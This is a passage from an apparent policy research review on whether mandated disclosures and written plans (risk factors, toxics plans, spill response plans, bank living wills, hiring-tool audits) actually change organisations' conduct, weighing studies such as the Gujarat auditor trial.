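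In this case the law decided who had to disclose, so managers could not select themselves into the group by choosing what to write. The fall in productivity also makes the result more believable, because slowing down to work more safely would reduce output per worker, while simply failing to record minor injuries would not. The citations don't depend on the mines' own reporting either, since inspectors write them.

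Even this comparison is imperfect, because Congress acted after an explosion killed 29 people at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia in April 2010. A listed company owned the mine, and other listed owners may have responded to the disaster more than private ones did. But Christensen and colleagues also examined share prices and mutual fund holdings, and concluded that greater awareness of safety was the likely explanation. Fund managers read financial reports, and few of them would have looked up inspection records for individual mines.

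Britain began to require listed companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions in 2013. One analysis compared British companies that had already been publishing their emissions voluntarily with voluntary reporters elsewhere that faced no new rule. After the requirement, the British companies' emissions fell by 11.8% relative to the others. Emissions relative to the size of the business fell by 11.7%.

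A plausible reason the rule affected companies that already reported their emissions is that, once every listed company had to publish them, investors and managers could compare each one with its competitors. Moving the figures into financial reports, which seems to have mattered for the mines, does not explain the effect, because the analysis tested for that separately. However, British power stations were also burning less coal in those years, which reduces the emissions a company reports for its electricity even if it does nothing. The analysis left out companies affected by some other changes and added a comparison within Britain to address such problems, but the 11.8% could still include some reductions that the rule did not cause.

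Nobody has compared numbers and narrative directly by requiring similar companies to publish one or the other. But the evidence that disclosure changes conduct is stronger for the mines and the British companies than for climate warnings. We would expect this because a company can improve its risk factors by hiring a better lawyer, but can improve its injury figures only by injuring fewer people or by misreporting, which can get it into serious trouble. Numbers are also easy to compare, which is partly why some managers acted when they found their companies near the top of the EPA's list of polluters.

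Disclosing figures is not enough by itself, though. Some companies voluntarily estimate how much climate change will cost or earn them. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Climate-Related Financial Impact Disclosures Relevant to Equity Markets?* (2025), many of these estimates have problems, such as the same dollar amount reported for several risks, or placeholders like "1" or "100". The cost of a future flood is a guess that nobody can check for years, unlike an inspector's citation, which records something that happened. Figures are also of little use for a disaster that has never happened, because the company has no record to publish.

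### If fewer companies have to write

Most listed companies may soon be free to drop their risk factors. The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status*, issued in May 2026, proposes to extend lighter reporting rules to all but the largest companies. Those that qualify would not have to include risk factors in their annual or quarterly reports, according to Hunton's *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework*. The SEC estimates that about 19% of public companies would remain in the largest category, down from 35% now, Mondaq reports. The SEC's *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) also proposes to withdraw climate disclosure rules that the agency adopted but never brought into effect.

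Nelson and Pritchard's results suggest that, without the mandate, companies that fear lawsuits would probably keep their risk factors, because the safe harbor would still protect forecasts that come with good warnings. Companies with less to fear would write less, as they did before 2005.

The change would also let researchers study whether the requirement affects how companies behave. They could compare companies just above the new size limit with those just below it, which should be similar in most other ways. If the exempt companies then borrowed more recklessly or had more accidents and breaches, the old requirement had probably been reducing these problems. If they behaved the same, the section had probably not changed how companies of that size behaved, even if investors had found it useful.

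## What happens when firms must write their own safety and pollution plans?

A meat packer must say in its safety plan what it will do about each hazard, which a company listing risk factors in its annual report need not do. An inspector can also walk in and check whether the packer is following the plan. Many planning rules for industry deal with harms that occur every year, such as injuries and toxic releases, so researchers can measure those harms as well as study the plans. With oil spills and bank failures, researchers have very little to measure until one happens.

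### When planning rules make sense

Food processors write some of the most detailed plans. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) adopted a system for meat and poultry called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). A company draws a flow chart of its production line and identifies each stage where it could prevent or remove contamination, such as cooking. For each stage it sets a limit, perhaps a minimum temperature, and decides how often staff will check it and what they will do if the temperature is too low. It keeps records for the inspectors.

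Coglianese and Lazer's case for planning rules is strongest where harm is hard to measure and firms vary widely, as in meat processing. Inspectors can't see or smell bacteria, laboratory results may arrive after the meat has shipped, and a plant that makes frozen pizza has little in common with one that grinds beef. Each company also knows its production line far better than the government does.

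A firm may also know about problems that it would rather not pay to fix. Coglianese and Lazer therefore think that requiring a firm to write a plan, but not to carry it out, is enough only where the public interest largely overlaps with the firm's own, as when a change reduces both chemical use and costs. Elsewhere, the government also has to enforce the plan. This is difficult because a regulator that doesn't know enough to choose the right equipment may not know enough to recognise a bad plan.

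### Toxic chemicals

Lori Bennear's *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* is probably the best evidence that a planning mandate can change conduct. In the 1990s, 14 states had laws that made factories plan how to reduce toxic pollution. Bennear followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants across the country and found that those covered by the laws reduced their total releases more than the others did. The covered plants were also more likely to take up "source reduction", which means creating less toxic waste, for example by switching to a different solvent.

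*Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, by Coglianese and Nash, reports that the covered plants cut their releases by nearly 60,000 pounds more than comparable plants. The average plant in another large study of US factories released about 252,000 pounds a year. If the plants Bennear studied were similar, the laws cut releases by the equivalent of roughly a quarter of a year's total. But a few enormous polluters raise averages like these, so the typical plant probably cut far fewer pounds.

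The extra reductions seem to have lasted about six years after a state adopted its law. This makes sense if plans work mainly by finding cheap improvements, because a plant can find each of those only once. Some participants at the conference that Coglianese and Nash summarise doubted that planning could achieve much more. They thought the largest environmental gains need big investments, which firms would make only if the government required particular equipment or set strict limits.

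Bennear's comparison has two main weaknesses. First, states chose whether to pass planning laws, and those that did may also have been pressuring polluters or helping them in other ways. The Massachusetts law that required plans, for instance, also set up an office to give firms free technical advice. Second, plants report their own releases to the federal Toxics Release Inventory, and regulators can seldom check the figures. A plant that has to study its chemicals may measure them better, which could raise or lower its reported releases even if its actual releases stay the same.

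*The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* (Bui, 2011) shows why both weaknesses matter. It covers other state programmes to prevent pollution, such as technical advice, grants, filing fees and penalties for failing to report, at 7,157 factories from 1988 to 2003. When a state adopted such programmes, reported releases fell by about 12%. Advice and education worked best. Some of the effect that Bennear attributes to planning may therefore come from the help that accompanied it.

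Bui also found that penalties for failing to report had little effect on most chemicals, and reduced reported releases only of those that regulators could monitor more easily. A plausible explanation is that regulators could verify those reports, but Bui did not test this separately, and the Clean Air Act also covers many of the same chemicals. Filing fees were associated with higher reported releases. Bui suspects that the fees changed what factories reported rather than what they released, since a firm that expects scrutiny would rather overstate its pollution than be caught understating it.

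Ranson, Cox and colleagues provide more direct evidence on source reduction in *The Impact of Pollution Prevention on Toxic Environmental Releases*. They analysed 334,000 source-reduction projects at 21,550 facilities between 1991 and 2012. For each project, they compared releases of the targeted chemical with releases of other chemicals at the same facility, and then with releases of the same chemical at other facilities in the industry. The average project reduced releases of the targeted chemical by 9–16% in its first year. Changing raw materials reduced releases a lot, while better inventory control had no detectable effect.

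These are the effects of projects, which many plants carried out without any planning law, but they help in judging Bennear's result. If planning laws cut releases by a quarter, and each project cut them by 9–16%, a plant would have needed about two or three extra projects for every chemical it released, assuming that the first-year reductions lasted and did not grow. Plants could have managed this over several years, or planning could have led them to choose better projects than average. The states' other efforts may also have produced part of the reduction. I trust the direction of Bennear's result more than its exact size.

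Some large companies, including Ford and General Motors, have told their suppliers to adopt ISO 14001, an international standard for systems in which a firm sets its own environmental goals and checks its progress. Coglianese and Nash describe a survey of 3,200 factories by Richard Andrews and colleagues. Managers whose customers had made them adopt such a system reported more improvement in energy use, recycling, and spills and leaks than managers without one. The two groups did not differ significantly in other areas. Using less energy and losing less material to leaks also saves firms money, so this fits the theory that compulsory planning works best where the firm benefits too. However, the results rely on managers' assessments of their own factories.

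### Injuries at work

Since 1991, California has required employers to have a written injury prevention programme. They must also train workers, look for hazards and fix them, and investigate the causes of injuries. The research organisation RAND published the first evaluation two decades later. The evaluation's lead author, John Mendeloff, called the safety effects "real, but not very large", according to Medical Xpress' *Workplace safety program can reduce injuries if aggressively enforced, study finds* (2012).

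The effects depended on what inspectors looked at. In about 5% of inspections, they cited an employer for failing to do something specific, such as train workers. Average injury rates at those workplaces fell by more than 20% over the next two years. In another 20%, the only violation of the rule they cited was the lack of a proper written programme, and those workplaces did not improve. According to ISHN, Mendeloff thought the programme had limited impact mainly because inspectors often did no more than read the document.

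The average penalty for lacking a written programme was only $150. A 20% reduction in injuries would prevent about one a year at a workplace with 100 employees, and Insurance Journal (2012) cites estimates that preventing an injury is worth $15,000 to $50,000. But if only one inspection in 20 leads to a 20% reduction, the average reduction across all inspected workplaces is about 1%.

RAND's comparison is more informative about enforcement than about plans. California's rule covers nearly all employers, so RAND had no similar firms without a mandate to compare with the cited ones. Inspectors may also have visited some workplaces because injuries there had been unusually high that year, in which case injuries would probably have fallen anyway. That problem could affect both groups of cited firms, but it may be worse among those cited for specific failings, because an injury can prompt an inspector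 to ask whether anyone investigated its cause.

*Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program* (2026) similarly found that enrolment was only weakly and inconsistently associated with injury rates, but firms that went on to complete their action plans had up to 14% fewer injuries that forced people to miss work, excluding COVID-19 cases. However, firms that finish a voluntary programme are probably more committed to safety to begin with. They may also have learned to handle claims differently, for instance by giving injured workers lighter duties so that they did not miss work.

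### Food and chemical accidents

Early food safety figures were encouraging. After HACCP began, USDA samples showed 10–60% less *Salmonella* than before, depending on the type of meat. The combined rate of illness from seven kinds of foodborne bacteria fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. Coglianese and Lazer, who report both figures, warn that these before-and-after comparisons don't account for other changes over the same period.

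When the USDA made meat packers write plans, it also set limits for *Salmonella* and tested for it. They may have become more careful because of the plans, the tests or both. Flaws in the plans suggest that the tests were partly responsible. USDA staff reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001 and found significant violations of the planning rules at 44 of them. At 42 plants, the company had not fully analysed its hazards, the step on which the rest of the plan depends. The 47 plants were less than 1% of those the USDA inspected, so they may not be typical.

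A 2001 court ruling gave researchers a chance to separate the two explanations. A federal appeals court held that the USDA had exceeded its powers in setting the *Salmonella* limits, partly because the bacteria may already be on raw meat when it reaches a plant. The planning rules remained in force. If the limits were mainly what kept contamination down, it should have risen once companies realised that the USDA could no longer enforce them in the same way, whereas if the plans mattered more, the ruling should have made little difference. Researchers would still have to account for the equipment companies had already bought and the staff they had already trained.

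Inspectors also had trouble judging what they saw. Officials at the USDA's two largest inspection offices thought they might need another five years to review all the plans in their areas. The Food and Drug Administration visited fish processors only once a year and usually checked a single product line. About half the time, that line wasn't running, so the inspector could only read the paperwork. Three years after the fish rules took effect, most processors' plans still did not comply with them.

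Planning rules for chemical plants are even harder to evaluate because serious accidents are rare. A study by Paul Kleindorfer, which Coglianese and Nash also describe, covered nearly 2,000 accidents at more than 15,000 facilities. It found that economic conditions, regulation and the surrounding community all influenced accident and injury rates. However, all of these facilities had to write accident-prevention plans, so the study could not compare them with similar plants that didn't have to.

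British evidence suggests that firms can improve their procedures without having fewer accidents. According to Coglianese and Nash's summary, facilities with environmental management systems kept better records and trained their workers more than similar facilities without them, but had no fewer accidents or enforcement actions. The research covered environmental systems in general, so it may understate the effect a plan aimed specifically at preventing explosions could have.

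The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, note in *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018) that it can be difficult to tell how planning requirements affect catastrophic risk. Governments usually combine them with narrower rules aimed at particular dangers, such as a minimum strength for pipes. This is sensible, but it makes the effect of the planning requirement harder to isolate.

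### Oil spills and "fantasy documents"

A factory manager who plans to use less solvent can tell whether the plan worked from the solvent bill at the end of the year, and perhaps also from the figures the factory has to publish. A company that plans for a giant oil spill may go decades without learning whether its plan works, though in the meantime the regulator can check whether the plan exists and whether some of the equipment is in the warehouse.

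On 24 March 1989, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled about 260,000 barrels of oil. Alyeska, a company owned by Exxon and other oil firms, was responsible for the initial response. Its state-approved plan included a scenario for a 200,000-barrel spill but described such a spill as highly unlikely. The plan called for equipment to reach a spill within five hours, but it took more than twice as long, partly because the barge meant to carry it was out of service. Crews recovered only a small fraction of the oil.

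In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke used Alyeska's plan as one of his main examples of what he called "fantasy documents". Clarke argued that an organisation can write a useful plan if it has relevant experience. An airport that clears snow every winter, for example, knows how many ploughs it needs. Nobody had ever recovered most of a huge spill from open water, so Alyeska had no such experience. Companies instead treated a huge spill as a larger version of the small ones they could handle. Clarke applied the same argument to American plans for surviving a nuclear war and for evacuating Long Island after a nuclear power accident.

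Clarke argued that the main purpose of a fantasy document is to persuade the public and the regulator that somebody has the danger under control. Nobody has to lie to do this, since planners can believe in their own plan, partly because nothing happens that contradicts it. But the plan can still do harm if it leads a government to accept a risk it would otherwise have refused.

Congress responded to the Alaskan spill with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. It required tankers and oil facilities to plan for a worst-case spill and to arrange in advance for the people and equipment they would need. The law also raised the amount companies could owe after a spill and phased in a requirement for tankers to have double hulls. Tanker spills in US waters later became much smaller and less frequent, but the hulls and the liability probably contributed more to this than the response plans, which only matter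 once oil is in the water.

Twenty-one years after the Alaskan spill, an explosion on the *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig killed 11 workers and started a leak in the Gulf of Mexico that lasted 87 days. BP, which operated the well, had a spill response plan of more than 500 pages, and the federal regulator had approved it. The plan listed walruses among the region's sensitive wildlife, although none live in the Gulf. It also named a wildlife expert who had died in 2005. At a congressional hearing, Representative Edward Markey pointed out that three other oil companies' plans also mentioned walruses, and two gave a telephone number for the same dead expert.

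The plan's figures for recovering oil mattered more than its embarrassing mention of walruses. BP claimed access to equipment rated to recover nearly 500,000 barrels a day. The government later estimated that the well had leaked 4.9 million barrels and that skimming boats had recovered about 3% of this. That is less than 150,000 barrels over the whole response, or under a third of the plan's figure for a single day. The leak was several times smaller than the worst case in the plan, so BP could not say that the disaster had exceeded its assumptions.

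These two failures are not a fair sample of spill plans. Both are famous because they went so badly, and companies deal with many smaller spills that never make the news. But the same walruses appeared in several firms' plans, which shows that those firms had bought much the same text and that neither they nor the regulator had read it closely. Worst-case plans are required mainly because of the largest spills, and for those there are few if any successes to weigh against the failures.

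Both disasters did lead to new equipment. After 1989, tugs escorted tankers leaving Valdez, and Alyeska set up a permanent response force that holds regular drills. After 2010, oil companies built devices to cap leaking wells in deep water, and the US regulator began asking drillers to show they had access to such equipment. An inspector can check whether a cap exists and whether a crew can lower it onto a wellhead, which is much easier than judging a claim about how much oil boats could recover in bad weather.

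### Plans for the death of a bank

After the 2008 financial crisis, governments wanted to be able to close a failing bank without spending public money or causing a panic. The US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 therefore required the biggest banks to write resolution plans, often called "living wills", which explain how they could go through bankruptcy in an orderly way. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, can jointly reject a plan as not credible. If the bank doesn't fix the plan, they can make it hold more capital or limit its growth, and eventually force it to sell parts of its business.

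The agencies have used some of these powers. In 2014 they criticised the plans of 11 large banks, partly for unrealistic assumptions about how customers and investors would behave in a crisis. In April 2016 they jointly rejected the plans of five banks, including JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America. Four of the five fixed the problems by the end of the year. The agencies barred the fifth, Wells Fargo, from setting up new international banking units or buying non-bank subsidiaries until it produced an acceptable plan in 2017.

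During these reviews, the largest banks simplified their legal structures and set aside cash and capital for subsidiaries that would need them in a crisis. This is a much bigger change than anyone has traced to a data management plan. The threat of rejection is a likely cause, since the agencies had asked for many of these changes. But regulators were also tightening the rules on capital and cash at the time, which gave banks other reasons to reorganise. A simpler bank should be easier to close, but nobody has tried closing one of these banks.

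The American bank failures of March 2023 were a limited test of the plans. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets, but Congress had loosened the rules in 2018 and regulators in 2019, so its parent company did not have to file a living will. The bank itself had to send a plan to the FDIC under a separate rule, but it submitted its first one in December 2022, which left hardly any time for the plan to change how the bank operated. In March, depositors withdrew $42 billion in a day and tried to withdraw another $100 billion the next morning. The government closed the bank and then guaranteed all its deposits, including those above the insurance limit.

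Credit Suisse is a much better test, because it was one of the world's most important banks and Swiss and foreign regulators had worked on its resolution plan for years. Under the plan, the authorities would have wiped out the shareholders and converted some of the bank's debt into new shares, so that investors, not taxpayers, would pay for the rescue. When customers rushed to withdraw their money in March 2023, the Swiss government instead used emergency powers to arrange the bank's sale to its rival UBS. The government supported the deal with public guarantees, and shareholders received about 3 billion Swiss francs.

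The Swiss finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, said afterwards that following the plan would have been legally possible but would have caused considerable economic damage. She had concluded that a government could not simply wind up a global bank this way. But the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, reviewed the episode later in 2023 and stood by the general approach, although it identified practical obstacles, such as how US securities law would apply when authorities converted a foreign bank's debt into shares.

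The plan might have worked, and ministers may have been too cautious. The plan may also have helped indirectly by giving the government an alternative to a sale, which could have strengthened its position with UBS. But it was meant to give the authorities an option they would be willing to use during a crisis weekend. Years of review had not established whether they would use it, and when the crisis came, they chose not to.

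Regulators can test parts of such a plan in advance. A rule adopted in 2024 lets the FDIC check whether a large bank can do some of what its plan describes, such as quickly giving potential buyers the information they need. A similar check could have revealed that Alyeska's barge was out of service. It is much harder to test in advance whether a minister will risk a financial crisis.

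## Why do some required plans change conduct while others stay on paper?

The largest American banks simplified their legal structures after regulators rejected their plans for how they would handle bankruptcy. BP had an approved plan for a giant oil spill but could not carry it out. Government agencies had reviewed both kinds of plan, so review alone does not explain the difference. Sociologists have studied gaps between official policy and daily practice since the 1970s, and they disagree about the causes. A few studies compare organisations that differed in one particular way, such as who paid the auditor.

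### Theories of symbolic compliance

By the 1970s, researchers had often found that people at work ignored their organisation's official procedures. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) proposed that organisations adopt many of these procedures because society expects them to, whether or not they help with the work. A school needs certified teachers and an approved curriculum to be recognised as a school, even if its pupils learn little. Following every such rule would disrupt the work, and close inspection would reveal how little the rules relate to it. Managers therefore keep the official structure but let staff do their jobs as they see fit, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Outsiders often accept this. For example, an education department that has certified a school may not want to discover that it teaches badly.

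If Meyer and Rowan are right, organisations under the same rule will write similar documents but behave differently, and inspections will become a formality. The gap between documents and behaviour should be widest where results are hard to judge. That would be a problem for planning mandates, which Coglianese and Lazer recommend when the government cannot easily measure the outcome.

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but left it unclear what employers had to do. Personnel managers and lawyers responded with grievance procedures and anti-discrimination policies. The sociologist Lauren Edelman and her colleagues analysed 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly accepted these procedures as evidence of compliance without asking whether they worked. A rule can therefore become weaker while its wording stays the same. Edelman's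 theory also suggests that letting people sue over a bad plan will achieve less than expected if judges only check that the organisation has one.

Michael Power, a professor of accounting, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors often cannot check what the public cares about, so they check the organisation's own system for controlling it. Organisations then build systems that produce good records. If he is right, paperwork should improve faster than the work it describes. California's safety inspectors audited this way when they read employers' written programmes and checked nothing else.

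An organisation can also do everything its policy says without achieving much. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish this from the more familiar gap between policy and practice. They argue that organisations are under growing pressure to follow their policies, but that the resulting practices may have little connection to the goal. The British facilities that kept better environmental records but had no fewer accidents may be an example of a mandate changing conduct without reducing harm.

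None of these theories requires bad faith. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through*, drew on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational companies. They found that companies under identical pressures decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons, some intentionally and others without anyone planning it. The remedy depends on the cause, because the prospect of an inspection may deter a company that is pretending, but a company that has never told anyone to carry out its plan may mainly need to put somebody in charge.

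### Auditors with no reason to please the client

The environmental audits that the Indian state of Gujarat has required since 1996 were a formality. Factories likely to pollute heavily must hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures their emissions and reports to the state regulator. But factories chose and paid their own auditors, and could buy an audit for as little as $200 to $300, less than it cost to take the measurements. The regulator could close a factory or strike off a dishonest auditor, but it did not trust the reports and barely reviewed them. Industry asked a court to abolish the audits because the regulator wasn't following up on them.

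*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a randomised trial in which the researchers and the regulator tested a reform at 473 factories. About half the factories continued to choose and pay their own auditors. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to the rest and paid them from a central fund, at a flat fee high enough to cover the cost of the measurements. Independent engineers visited unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, auditors were paid more if their figures were closer to the engineers'.

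Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For airborne particles from boiler chimneys, they placed 73% of factories in a narrow band just below the limit, but the engineers found only 19% there. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time and reported more accurately in the reformed one, so better auditors alone don't explain the improvement.

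About six months after the last audits, factories in the reformed group also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because of cleaner water. On one common measure of organic waste in water, a reduction that large would be about 43 milligrams per litre. Factories whose waste water received no further treatment averaged 191 milligrams per litre on that measure, and the legal limit was 30.

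The reductions came from the dirtiest factories, so the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Accurate reports gave a factory a reason to clean up only if the regulator was likely to punish it, and the regulator was far more likely to punish the worst polluters. It threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases where it found a factory at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where the factory was less than 1.5 times over the limit.

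The true reduction could be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.41 standard deviations, and the estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. The trial also could not show which of the changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Reported pollution jumped when the bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. Duflo and colleagues doubt that the parts would have worked well separately. A higher fee without checks, for example, would have let auditors keep the extra money and carry on as before.

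The trial tested pollution audits rather than plans, but it is the best available evidence on follow-up. Both groups of factories had the same pollution limits, the same regulator and the same duty to submit a yearly audit. They differed in who chose and paid the auditors and in whether anyone checked the auditors' readings, so factories in the reformed group could expect the regulator to receive credible reports. The result also helps to separate two reasons why audits fail. Auditors in Gujarat could measure pollution but had little reason to do it honestly, whereas even an independent auditor of BP's spill plan could not have measured how much oil the boats would recover from a spill that had not happened.

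### Regulators who keep watching

The EPA reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. To qualify, they must also take steps to prevent a repeat, so the policy produces many promises to behave better. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, used records from 1993 to 2003 to examine when industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act kept such promises.

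Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to keep a promise to self-regulate if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. Facilities were less likely to do so if they had promised under an explicit threat of sanctions, and significantly less likely if they had a poor compliance record. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace traditional enforcement.

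The finding about threats is a problem for mandates, because organisations have no choice about writing a required plan. A company that makes a promise to avoid a penalty gets what it wanted once the regulator accepts the promise. However, a general rule that every firm must plan may not have the same effect as a threat aimed at one firm. The findings also don't imply that regulators should give up penalties. *Virtue or Else*, Ruvinsky's article about the research, quotes another scholar, Salzman, as saying that plenty of data link "big sticks" to better compliance.

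Short and Toffel's evidence is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat because regulators did not assign surveillance at random. They tend to watch facilities where they expect trouble, and close surveillance may improve conduct whether or not a facility has promised anything. A promise under the policy could also require little of a company, since the violations companies typically reported were minor. Still, the results agree with RAND's finding in California that injuries fell only where inspectors cited more than missing paperwork.

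Short suggests in Ruvinsky's article that activists can be "another source of surveillance" besides inspectors. The study did not test this, and activists can fill that role only if they can see what a company is doing.

### Putting somebody in charge

From 1971, the US government required its contractors to write affirmative action plans. Each year a contractor had to compare its workforce with the available labour and set goals and a timetable for employing women and minorities. It also had to make a staff member responsible for the plan, with enough authority, resources and access to top management to carry it out.

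*Best Practices or Best Guesses* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) compared affirmative action plans with six other diversity measures at 708 private workplaces between 1971 and 2002. It combined a survey of each employer's diversity measures with the workforce figures the employer had to report to the government every year. Affirmative action plans, diversity committees and full-time diversity staff led to the broadest increases in the share of managers who were white women, black women or black men. Mentoring and networking programmes had modest effects. Diversity training and evaluations of managers' performance on diversity were the least effective, although they worked better at workplaces that had also made somebody responsible for diversity.

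Kalev and colleagues explain this with the same theory of decoupling. If all managers share responsibility for diversity but it is nobody's main job, those with production targets to meet will neglect it, whereas a committee or a specialist will keep asking about it. Serge Taylor thought environmental impact statements had changed the US Forest Service in the same way.

An employer may appoint a diversity manager when it decides to take diversity seriously, and that decision could also explain its later hiring. The government figures also put everyone above first-line supervisor into one category, so the gains could have been mostly in the lowest ranks of management. Because an affirmative action plan includes both a document and a responsible person, the study can't isolate the document's effect. The results for committees and diversity staff suggest that the person matters a good deal.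 *How Firms Turn Middle Managers into Diversity Leaders*, Kalev and Dobbin's later research on more than 800 firms, found that "paper" policies often had adverse effects, while diversity taskforces and recruitment programmes led by managers worked very well.

Written goals may still matter even if organisations miss them. Kalev and colleagues cite a study by the economist Jonathan Leonard of 3,091 contractors with affirmative action plans. Their goals were wildly optimistic, and almost none of them met the goals, but the goals nevertheless had a positive effect on hiring. An auditor who checked only whether employers had reached their targets would have judged the plans a near-total failure. (Employers who set higher goals may have intended to hire more women and minorities anyway.)

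President Trump revoked the order behind these plans in January 2025. Researchers could now check whether former contractors' workforces change relative to those of other employers, though the administration has also discouraged diversity programmes at companies without government contracts.

### Organisations that decide whether the rule applies

In July 2023, New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, which covers automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion, such as software that ranks job applications. Employers must have an independent auditor test these tools for race and sex bias every year, and must publish the results and tell applicants about the tools. The law requires an audit rather than a plan, but it shows what can happen when organisations decide for themselves whether a rule covers them.

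For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%). The fines were low, at $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024).

The 95% of employers without a published audit did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used automated tools, and others may have stopped using them because of the law, an effect that a count of published audits would miss. The law applies only if a tool replaces or substantially assists human judgement. An employer whose recruiters make the final decision can conclude that its software is not covered, and it doesn't have to explain this to anyone. Wright and colleagues call the result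 "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer broke the law or was never subject to it.

Nearly all of the published audits reported that each group's selection rate was at least 80% of the highest group's, a common rule of thumb for detecting discrimination. The tools may have been fair, but an employer that received a bad result could also have reconsidered whether the law covered its tool, so the published audits may not be typical.

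New York City did little to resolve the uncertainty. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective" and criticised its handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among 32 companies in which city officials had found one problem. The city has promised improvements, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

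Job applicants could do little to make up for weak enforcement. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, which describes a related study, found that applicants could not be expected to find or use the notices and audits. A rejected applicant is also unlikely to know that software was involved or that an audit should exist.

New York is a single case, and low fines and weak enforcement could have produced much the same result under a clearer law. But other rules have had similar problems. The SEC's climate guidance let each company decide whether climate change was important enough to mention, and the NEPA process lets an agency conclude that its own project will have no significant effects. A cut-off based on size has a different weakness, since firms can stay just below it, but an outsider can check whether a firm is above it.

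### The five fields compared

The table compares the typical arrangements in each field. In the last column, "moderate" means researchers found an effect using a reasonable but imperfect comparison group, and "weak" means they relied on opinions or had no good comparison. No field has strong evidence from a randomised trial of the documents themselves.

| Field | Can someone refuse the plan? | Are its promises checkable? | Does anyone follow up? | Can outsiders act? | Are results measured? | Strength of evidence on conduct |
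|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data management plans | Yes, but sanctions are rare | Some | Rarely | Few can | Rarely | Weak; no sign of a large effect |
| Ethics review | Yes, boards have a veto | Mostly | Riskier studies, unevenly | Few can | Rarely across studies | Weak; boards change protocols, but safety benefits are unknown |
| Environmental impact statements | Not under NEPA | Few | Rarely | Yes, in court, but less since 2025 | Rarely | Weak; small design changes seem common |
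| Corporate risk disclosures | No | Few | Rarely | Investors can sue or sell | Only if a rule requires figures | Weak for warnings; moderate for figures |
| Safety and pollution plans | Varies widely | Often | Inspections, often of paperwork | Few can | Often for pollution and injuries, not disasters | Moderate for toxic releases; weak for disasters |

Required plans are most clearly linked to changes in conduct where results are measured. The most convincing effects are on toxic releases, mine injuries and British companies' carbon emissions, all of which were measured. But researchers can detect an effect only where there is data, so the table would look similar even if plans worked equally well everywhere. Ethics boards, for example, may prevent a great deal of harm that nobody has recorded.

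Lori Bennear's study of toxics planning laws partly separates the effect of planning from that of public reporting. Factories in states with and without the laws reported their releases to the same federal inventory, so public reporting alone doesn't explain why the factories that had to plan did better. Planning, or something else those states did, must have contributed. The study also suggests that a plan can work without every feature in the table. Massachusetts keeps its toxics plans secret and doesn't make firms carry them out, but such plans are probably enough only where the safer choice also saves the firm money.

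Follow-up has the best experimental support, which comes from the Gujarat trial, although that trial did not involve plans. The studies of California employers and the EPA's self-policing policy also support it, but their designs are weaker. In Gujarat and California, conduct improved when somebody checked what was happening on site, while reading the paperwork achieved much less.

There is only suggestive evidence that plans change conduct more when a regulator can refuse them. Banks reorganised after regulators rejected their plans, but those regulators were tightening other rules at the same time. The power to refuse also has little effect if regulators don't use it well. NIH can terminate a grant over a broken data plan, but there is no public sign that it does. A federal regulator approved oil spill plans for the Gulf of Mexico that mentioned walruses, which don't live there.

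The contribution of outsiders is even harder to judge. Investors and fund managers seem to have helped make mines safer once they had figures they could compare. Courts gave opponents of federal projects influence, but also encouraged agencies to write longer statements to protect themselves. In New York, outsiders who might have acted could not tell which employers the law covered.

Five fields are too few to separate the effects of five features, especially because the features tend to occur together. A government that worries enough about a danger to hire good inspectors will often set limits and collect figures as well. Differences in the tasks may also explain much of the difference between fields. For example, nobody can practise on a giant oil spill.

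### Can a paper plan become real over time?

Defenders of weak mandates can argue that an organisation may come to follow a plan it first wrote for show. Staff hired to write plans may gain influence, employees may start to believe what the organisation says about itself, and critics can quote its promises back at it. If so, studies of a mandate's first few years would underestimate its effect.

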